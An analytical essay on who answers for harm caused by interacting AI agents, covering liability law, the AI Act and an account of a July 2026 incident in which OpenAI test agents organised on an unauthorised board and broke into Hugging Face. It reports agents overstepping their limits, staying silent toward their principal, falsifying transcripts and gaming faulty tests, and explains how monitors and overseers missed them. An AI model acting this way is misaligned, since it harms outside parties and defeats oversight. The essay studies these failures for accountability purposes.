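Together, the saline agents do not even qualify as a single agent. They had no shared representation of the order, since "600" meant bags at one end of the chain and cartons at the other. They also had no common goal, because the hospital's agents were trying to stock the wards and the supplier's agent was trying to fill orders. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview, List says a crowd flowing through a public space can have patterns of its own without being an agent. The saline chain seems more like that crowd than the committee.

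Carlini's 16 compiler-writing agents come closer to meeting List's conditions. Their repository recorded the state of the work, the tests gave them a common goal, and together they changed the code. But the team had no procedure for judging whether it should release a compiler with known faults, and nobody outside the team could have argued with it about that decision. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet his conditions one day. Until then, he would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if legal representatives took full responsibility for them, or perhaps under strict liability, which makes an owner or operator pay for harm even when they are not at fault.

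*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility can plausibly fill a gap only by applying norms about group responsibility that need their own justification. That may be right as philosophy, but with such an agreement the patient would still have known whom to sue.

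Even a group that met every condition would be hard to penalize. A court can take a company's assets, and List asks in the interview what the equivalent would be for AI. The four saline agents own nothing, and deleting them would not pay for the patient's treatment.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) note that corporate law assigns liability to the firm as a single entity instead of to its employees, and they propose similar legal and technical structures for collectives of agents. In their proposed controlled market, every agent would have an identity linked to a verified legal owner, even if another agent had created it. An agent would deposit a bond before accepting a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, it would forfeit the bond to the injured party or to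 an insurance pool.

A bond covers harm only up to its size. If the saline agents had deposited €10,000 and the patient's injury cost €90,000, the patient would be €80,000 short unless the owners also had to pay. Corporate law is a mixed precedent because it makes a company answer as a unit but usually protects the shareholders from its debts. A firm could exploit a similar rule by giving its riskiest work to a collective with almost no assets. List argues that regulators should be able to require corporations to have sufficient assets or insurance. The overseer might also return the bond, since agents that followed their specifications may have been neither malicious nor negligent. The most useful part of the proposal is probably the link to a legal owner, who can explain why the agent was there and has property to lose.

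### Developers, deployers and whoever connected the agents

In List's view, people can answer for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. At the hospital, these people might be the purchasing manager, the board and the engineer who laid out the order form.

One reason to hold a developer responsible is that it can test an agent before release and correct a fault for every customer at once. The developer may reply that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do, which is the argument that led Matthias to his responsibility gap. But List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer, and he seems right, because a company can know that its product is unpredictable and sell it anyway. Developers have a better defence when the harm arises from a connection they knew nothing about. For example, the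 company that trained the language model behind the purchasing agent had no say in what the hospital or the supplier meant by "quantity".

A deployer chose to use the agent, profits from it and decides what it may do. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check the information themselves. The court reasoned that the summaries were above all an expression of Google's business activities (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google both develops and deploys the system, so the court did not have to choose between developer and deployer, but the same reasoning could apply to a hospital that uses an agent to buy its supplies.

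A deployer usually can't inspect the model it rents or see far down the chain of agents. Anita Srinivasan points out in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the deployer may not even know which other agents took part in a task.

The saline mistake arose between two agents, which is a good reason to question whoever connected them. The purchasing platform handled orders from many hospitals and could have required every order to state a unit. Its operator might reply that the platform only passes messages along. If the law made platforms pay for every misunderstanding between their customers, some might stop offering shared rules, which would leave hospitals and suppliers worse off.

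Srinivasan considers systems in which a coordinating agent, rather than a person, chooses specialist agents from other companies while it works. She suggests that the law could presume the coordinating agent's developer to be primarily responsible unless the developer shows otherwise. An injured person would then know whom to pursue first, but this presumption would not help with the saline order, which had no coordinating agent.

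### The supervisor who absorbs the blame

An organisation may also blame an employee who was supposed to be monitoring the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

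One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to fly by hand. Much of the public discussion was about the pilots' serious mistakes. Elish also drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

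Operators in a crumple zone are sometimes at fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking at a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber for poor supervision of its drivers.

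Suppose the hospital had required a clerk to approve every saline order. With 400 orders in an eight-hour day, the clerk would have 72 seconds for each, and the screen would show a forecast of 600 beside an order for 600. After the delivery, the clerk would appear in the log as the last person who could have stopped it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that supposedly autonomous systems typically depend on hidden workers who correct them, and that these workers may face liability when something goes wrong.

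The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, found a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Blaming the officer who orders their use sometimes means blaming someone for actions they could not control, while blaming nobody is unfair to the casualties. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons for the foreseeable future. The hospital can resolve its problem more easily, by answering for the order as an organisation and judging the clerk only by what a person could reasonably notice in 72 seconds.

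### Proving fault when several agents contributed

A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The patient might have to show that a careful hospital would have put a unit on its form, and that the clinic would then have received its saline in time. Most of the evidence would be in the potential defendants' logs.

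Sometimes a claimant may have no failure of care to prove. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

Courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to prove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters in California carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet struck him in the eye. He couldn't show which hunter had fired it. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that he was not the cause, and held both liable because neither could. The ruling depended on both hunters having been careless, so it would not help the patient against three organisations that had all behaved reasonably.

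When several defendants are liable for the same injury, joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the full amount from any of them. If a court awarded the patient €90,000 against the hospital, the checking firm and the supplier, the patient could collect all of it from the supplier. The supplier would then have to recover what it could from the other two. If the checking firm were bankrupt, the hospital and the supplier, not the patient, would bear its share of the loss.

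Srinivasan warns that courts cannot divide fault among developers without a record of what passed between the agents at each handoff. Under joint and several liability, that division matters more to the defendants than to the patient. But the patient must still establish that each defendant is liable, and the missing records matter a great deal for that.

Employers often have to pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. An anonymous referee of List's paper suggested holding deployers liable for their AI agents in a similar way. A court would ask whether the agent, while serving the deployer's purposes, acted unreasonably by an objective standard, so it would not matter that the agent has no moral understanding. This looks promising when a single agent does something foolish, but it is less useful when each agent acted sensibly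 and the harm came only from the combination of their actions.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan notes that the law does not settle which company should answer for harm that arises when three companies' agents interact.

### Defective products in European law

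Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union has revised its product liability directive to cover software, including AI. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must adopt them in national law by that date. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

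The directive, published by the Council of the EU, treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it, so the developer of the purchasing agent could not rely entirely on showing that the agent worked well alone. A court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, but a lawyer might try the same argument against the checking agent.

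A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use, so the hospital could count as the manufacturer of an agent it built itself. Manufacturers are also liable for defective components that they connected to their product or allowed others to connect. A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the larger product's design or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. It is unclear how courts will apply these rules to the saline chain, where no one made a larger product and each organisation could describe the others' agents as the components.

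The directive may help the patient most with evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, and if the defendant doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the case is still too technically complex to prove, the court must presume a defect, or its link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption. The patient could use these rules to see the checking firm's logs, even without a contract with the firm.

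If several manufacturers are liable, the patient can collect the whole amount from any of them. The manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the patient, so the purchasing platform's terms could only determine how the companies divide the cost among themselves.

However, the directive protects only natural persons, and only against injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. Losing money is not enough. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. For the saline order, the likely position in an EU country is roughly as follows, although national laws differ:

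| Loss | Contract | Negligence | Revised directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's invoice and storage costs | Depends on the platform's terms | Difficult, because the loss is purely financial | Not covered |
| Clinic's cost of buying saline elsewhere | Only if the supplier had promised a delivery date | Difficult, for the same reason | Not covered |
| Patient's kidney damage | Probably no contract to rely on | Possible with proof of fault and causation | Possible if a defective agent caused it |

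### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act divides duties mainly between providers, who develop AI systems or put their own names on them, and deployers, who use them in their work. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it record events automatically and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. That last duty could protect some employees from becoming moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over, because a clerk with 72 seconds per order hardly has the means to supervise the system.

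The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, which Medsker and Virmani see as part of a retreat from regulation. A program that orders saline for a patient would probably not count as high-risk anyway. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Any fine under the Act would not go to the patient.

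In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in negligence claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The Act sets out the precautions companies must take, but not who should pay for losses such as the clinic's extra saline.

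In the United States, the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, wants the law changed so that AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps especially serious for model developers. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

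### Charging a party that could not have prevented the harm

The strongest reason for strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, is that fault in these systems is hard to prove. Suppose the missing unit has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing €50,000 of harm, and the hospital could prevent this with a check that costs €2,000 a year. The expected harm is €5,000 a year, so the check is worth buying. But if injured people can prove negligence only one time in five, the hospital can expect to pay €1,000 a year, and it saves money by skipping the check. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full €5,000 and would buy the check.

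This works only if the party that pays can do something about the risk. The checking firm had no access to the supplier's catalogue, so having to pay €5,000 a year would not have helped it find out that saline came in cartons. It would have raised its prices, bought insurance or gone out of business. But a party that can't prevent a harm directly can sometimes put pressure on one that can. The firm might have refused to review any more orders until someone gave it the catalogue.

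Spreading liability widely can also weaken the incentive to check. If the hospital, the checking firm and the supplier expect to split the €5,000 equally, each would owe about €1,667, so none would pay the full €2,000 for the check. They could arrange to share its cost because they already have an agreement. But the owners of agents that meet on the open internet may never have heard of one another, so there the law may do better to place liability on one party, as Srinivasan's presumption would.

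The European directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. If this defence succeeds, an injured person may get nothing, which leaves the gap that Matthias described. Member states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies it. The defence should fail in the saline case anyway, because engineers have long known that programs can confuse units, which is how NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999.

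Paying is also different from answering in Bovens's sense, and payment alone would not stop the same four agents from repeating the order. Insurers might do more to prevent that. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could charge more to cover riskier agents and refuse to cover those without adequate controls, although they will find it hard to price new systems with little record of past losses.

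Matthias's objection that people are fairly responsible only for what they can control is persuasive about blame but less so about compensation, because somebody has to bear the cost of the kidney damage and the patient had no more control over the agents than anyone else. The hospital and the supplier at least chose to let the agents trade on their behalf, benefited from them and could have bought insurance. That argument applies to both, so it does not help to decide between them. Their contract could specify who pays when two agents read the same number differently, and give whoever pays a right to see the other's records.

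## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: who did what, and who answered

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

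The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents had misunderstood the scoring, so the attack could not have improved their results.

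According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect customer data refers to its own customers.

### How the agents organised themselves

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the board, at first mostly to ask each other questions. Dozens or hundreds of agents later worked together on shared projects.

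About ten hours after the first post, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent took over the work. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with the new agent.

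Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face. One became a coordinator soon after making a technical breakthrough, and assigned agents to different parts of the operation. An agent could apparently gain authority by having plenty of computing time or by finding something the others needed.

The agents also developed rules that let an agent claim ownership of shared work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to act without the owner. It considered what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

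The rules did not always work well. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto on a risky proposal, received no reply and went ahead. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work.

Agents sometimes restrained one another. One that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for permission, and dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it. But an agent could also lead another to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes one that doubted whether it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued.

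A few agents refused to take part, but none alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting the problem was not its task, and others saw no easy way to do it. The agents often reported to one another but not to OpenAI, their principal.

### Was no one in control?

No single agent controlled the group. The coordinators assigned only part of the work, and other agents could ignore them. But the group was not leaderless. Like the informal leaders Freeman described, the coordinators had influence that no one had formally given them. Activity fell sharply after many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on 12 July. Because so many stopped at once, it is hard to tell how much the loss of the coordinators contributed to the drop.

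OpenAI owned every agent, chose the tasks and budgets, and could end the test, an arrangement Reid and colleagues would call singular governance. The claim that no one was in control is therefore least accurate when applied to people. From 8 to 19 July, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but did not realise it needed to. Hugging Face could only lock the agents out of its own systems, which it did on 13 July.

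### Six days with the records

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI invited them to its premises for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators eventually had 1.2 million entries from the message board, mostly fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The roughly 285 transcripts available on the second visit covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. Until the third visit, the investigators had thought that the successor's name referred to a phase of a project. With nearly complete records, they could see that the successor was an agent and trace its assignments.

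Wijk and colleagues also tested whether the records were complete. They had AI agents take 100 random messages from the board and search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. The AI agents found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. This check is useful when the organisation under investigation supplies the evidence.

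Nobody could have read all this in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra does not believe the model deceived them, but says there is no way to confirm this. Using another company's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its records.

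Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. An agent's own account is therefore weak evidence unless it matches a record the agent could not have influenced. Tamper-evident logs would not solve this problem, because these entries were false when they were written. The investigators found only falsifications that were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

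OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. These logs may be different from the transcripts in which the investigators found false entries, but outsiders cannot easily check.

The scope of the investigation was a more serious limit on accountability. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned changes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

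The investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings. Still, investigators who need an invitation can more easily examine the agents than examine the company that invited them. Their report is a careful audit of what the agents did, but it leaves open why people at OpenAI did not stop them sooner.

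### What OpenAI accepted and changed

On 26 August, the day the independent report appeared, OpenAI published its own. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. The dates in OpenAI's technical report show how many chances it had to intervene:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
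| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents using a message board during a test, but advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discovered that agents had compromised an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
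| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

OpenAI had not applied all the safeguards from its public products to these tests. It already had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they were not running on this evaluation. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

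OpenAI now requires this monitoring when it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. New rules are meant to specify which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, before this rule existed, the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue.

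These changes are mostly control in Bovens's sense, but OpenAI also explained much of its own conduct. The main gap in its explanation is the decision of 27 June. OpenAI attributes the advice to "on-call response staff" without saying why they gave it or what they knew about the events in May. Withholding their names may be fair to them, but an outside forum would want to know their reasons. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

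An internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the company's response. These two bodies may be able to demand answers that METR and Redwood could not, but they belong to the organisation whose conduct is in question.

### California's lawsuit

Fifteen states called for transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

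California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He rejects "rogue" AI as an explanation. The claims rest on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights that a community shares.

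Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Neither Hugging Face nor the owners of the five datasets are parties to the case.

The dispute is also about access to information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, the state learned less about some matters than METR and Redwood did by invitation.

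OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. His first point has some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. But this does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, since it could equally mean that several companies had been careless.

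In early December the case was still at an early stage, and Bonta's allegations were unproven. The two sides disagree about how OpenAI discovered the problem. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and contact with Hugging Face then confirmed the connection. Unlike METR and Redwood, a court could require evidence to settle this.

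### What the agents caused and what OpenAI has to answer for

Together, the 700 attacking agents clearly caused the break-in, but removing any one of them might have changed little. Other agents might well have organised without the one that started the main message board, which looks like an obvious cause, because they had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier. Perhaps no single attacker was a cause under the but-for test, which counts an agent as a cause only if the break-in would not have happened without it.

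OpenAI's decisions pass the same test more easily. If it had kept the tests paused after 5 July, its agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. If its monitors had been running, OpenAI estimates that staff would have had time to intervene. The people who wrote the test also contributed by unintentionally including impossible tasks. But OpenAI decided to run it with tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing time to run for days.

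OpenAI writes that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". That appears to be true, but OpenAI may still have been at fault for letting the agents run without adequate supervision. The agents cannot answer for the attack in OpenAI's place. OpenAI has locked away the research model behind most of the attack, which may prevent a repeat but does not explain the attack to Hugging Face or compensate the company for it.

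Whether OpenAI was at fault depends largely on what it could have foreseen. In its technical report, the company attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and some of the software weaknesses involved were previously unknown. But OpenAI needed only to recognise that agents which had already escaped their limits might do so again, even if it could not predict exactly how.

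A better defence for individual employees is that each knew only part of what was happening. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff learned of one in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. This looks more like the problem of many hands than a responsibility gap. Between them, people at OpenAI had seen enough to justify stopping the tests, and it is fair to ask the company why nobody put the information together.

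## Where the comparison with scientists and organisations fails

The agents that attacked Hugging Face developed their own rules and leaders, and Rao describes a dispute over how to interpret this. Some people see an early machine civilisation, while others see an ordinary security failure involving badly isolated software and exposed credentials. People who take the first view may expect agents to hold one another to rules, as scientists do.

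Scientists hold one another accountable without central control only under certain conditions. Polanyi's scientists judged one another's work at least partly independently, shared standards, cared about their reputations and could leave. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI agents meet these conditions poorly.

### Checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose three agents check every order at a hospital, and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that all three miss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If they always miss the same errors, 10% slip through, the same as with one agent.

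Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

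9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

More models of this kind would not help much, since the formula never gives more than the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes at that correlation. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

People share errors too, like the four specialists who had all learned the same faulty statistical test. Kohli estimates that human panels had about twice as many independent votes as the models. This comparison may overstate how independent the human votes were, because a mistake that most of the 100 people shared counted as the right answer.

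Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

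A common remedy is to use a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this achieves less than people might expect. If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is c, then:

share that both miss = p² + c × p(1 − p)

In one test, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. The table applies those figures to hypothetical checkers.

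| Two checkers | Each misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Identical misses | 10% | 1 | 10% |

Here a more accurate checker helps more than one that differs more from the other model. In the tests, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim in 8.9% of cases when they came from different families, and in 9.8% when they came from the same family. Under a second way of reading the models' judgements, the same-family pairs had the lower rate.

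Checks that don't depend on a model's judgement avoid much of this problem. Carlini's 16 agents were copies of one model and probably shared many blind spots, but their code still had to pass tests and work alongside files that GCC had compiled. Comparing the saline order with the supplier's catalogue would have been another such check.

### What an agent has to lose

A scientist who fakes a result may lose their career. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) divides the usual ways of disciplining someone who acts for another into dismissal, legal penalties and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation, and argues that all are hard to apply to AI agents. An agent may exist for only one session, so there may be nothing left to penalize by the time anyone discovers what it did.

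*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested sanctions on agents that did persist. Ten agents running on a Grok model lived in a simulated town where they could steal, intimidate and punch, and could report one another. When the researchers gave the town a signed record of every action, 92% of reports led to proof, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. But the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed crimes against the agents that had reported them.

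This is weaker evidence against sanctions than it seems. One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The penalties were also too low to deter crime. An offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even when proof was certain, the expected loss was only about 69 points, so a calculating human might have carried on too. The other agents committed 28 crimes without the signed record and 11 with it, but the researchers had also told them that proof was certain, which may explain the difference.

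The most common answer to the problem of short-lived agents is to give them persistent identities and reputation scores. An agent would then have something like a career, because customers could look up its past conduct. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this works. At each point, an agent can stay honest and keep its future business, or cheat once and start again with a worse reputation or a new name.

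Suppose a good reputation is worth €1,000 in future business, a new identity costs €10, and a customer has just prepaid €1,500. Cheating then pays:

€1,500 − €1,000 − €10 = €490

A €500 deposit that the agent would forfeit removes the profit. But deposits also make honest work more expensive, and a better reputation attracts larger orders, which are more tempting to steal.

Reputation scores have already performed poorly in one public registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a system that lets anyone register an agent and rate others on a public blockchain. More than 170,000 agents had registered on three blockchains by May 2026. Between 59% and 91% of the reviewers, depending on the blockchain, appeared to be coordinated fakes. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 cents.

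Two proposals aim to make reviews harder to fake. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a rating based on payments that agents have actually made, designed to make manipulation cost money. Reid and colleagues would tie every identity to a verified principal, so that others could see when many seemingly satisfied customers belonged to one company.

An agent may change while its name stays the same. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classical reputation systems do not directly deal with operators who replace an agent's code. If the supplier switched its agent to a cheaper model, the new model would inherit a reputation it had not earned. The opposite problem arises if a court penalizes the model itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that this would also punish every "innocent" copy, while penalizing a single account would let someone open another.

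Some writers think agents could have enough at stake to respond to sanctions directly. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that AI systems with property could be deterred much as corporations are. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that an agent need not feel fear to be deterred, because anything that pursues goals may change its behaviour when a penalty interferes with them. Deterring agents by threatening their property is plausible, but it requires an agent that cares about keeping that property. *Governing AI Agents* warns that an agent that valued its own money could have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom might resist being switched off.

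It seems safer to make sure the principal has something to lose. A principal can lose a deposit, access to a platform or customers, and can then change the agent.

### How agents learn what the group accepts

Polanyi thought scientists kept common standards by looking at their neighbours' work. Agents also look at one another's work, but doing so can lead them to break rules as well as keep them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

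Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. For example, a test might require a program that adds numbers to return 6 for 2 + 3. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code to fit particular tests, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test or report the problem, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

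Some agents could also open a file showing their teammates' code. Software automatically labelled code that passed the tests "accepted" and all other code "rejected", so a successful cheat counted as accepted work. These results come from several experiments with the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
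| A teammate's cheat, accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but then reversed by an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, judged by an AI reviewer that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

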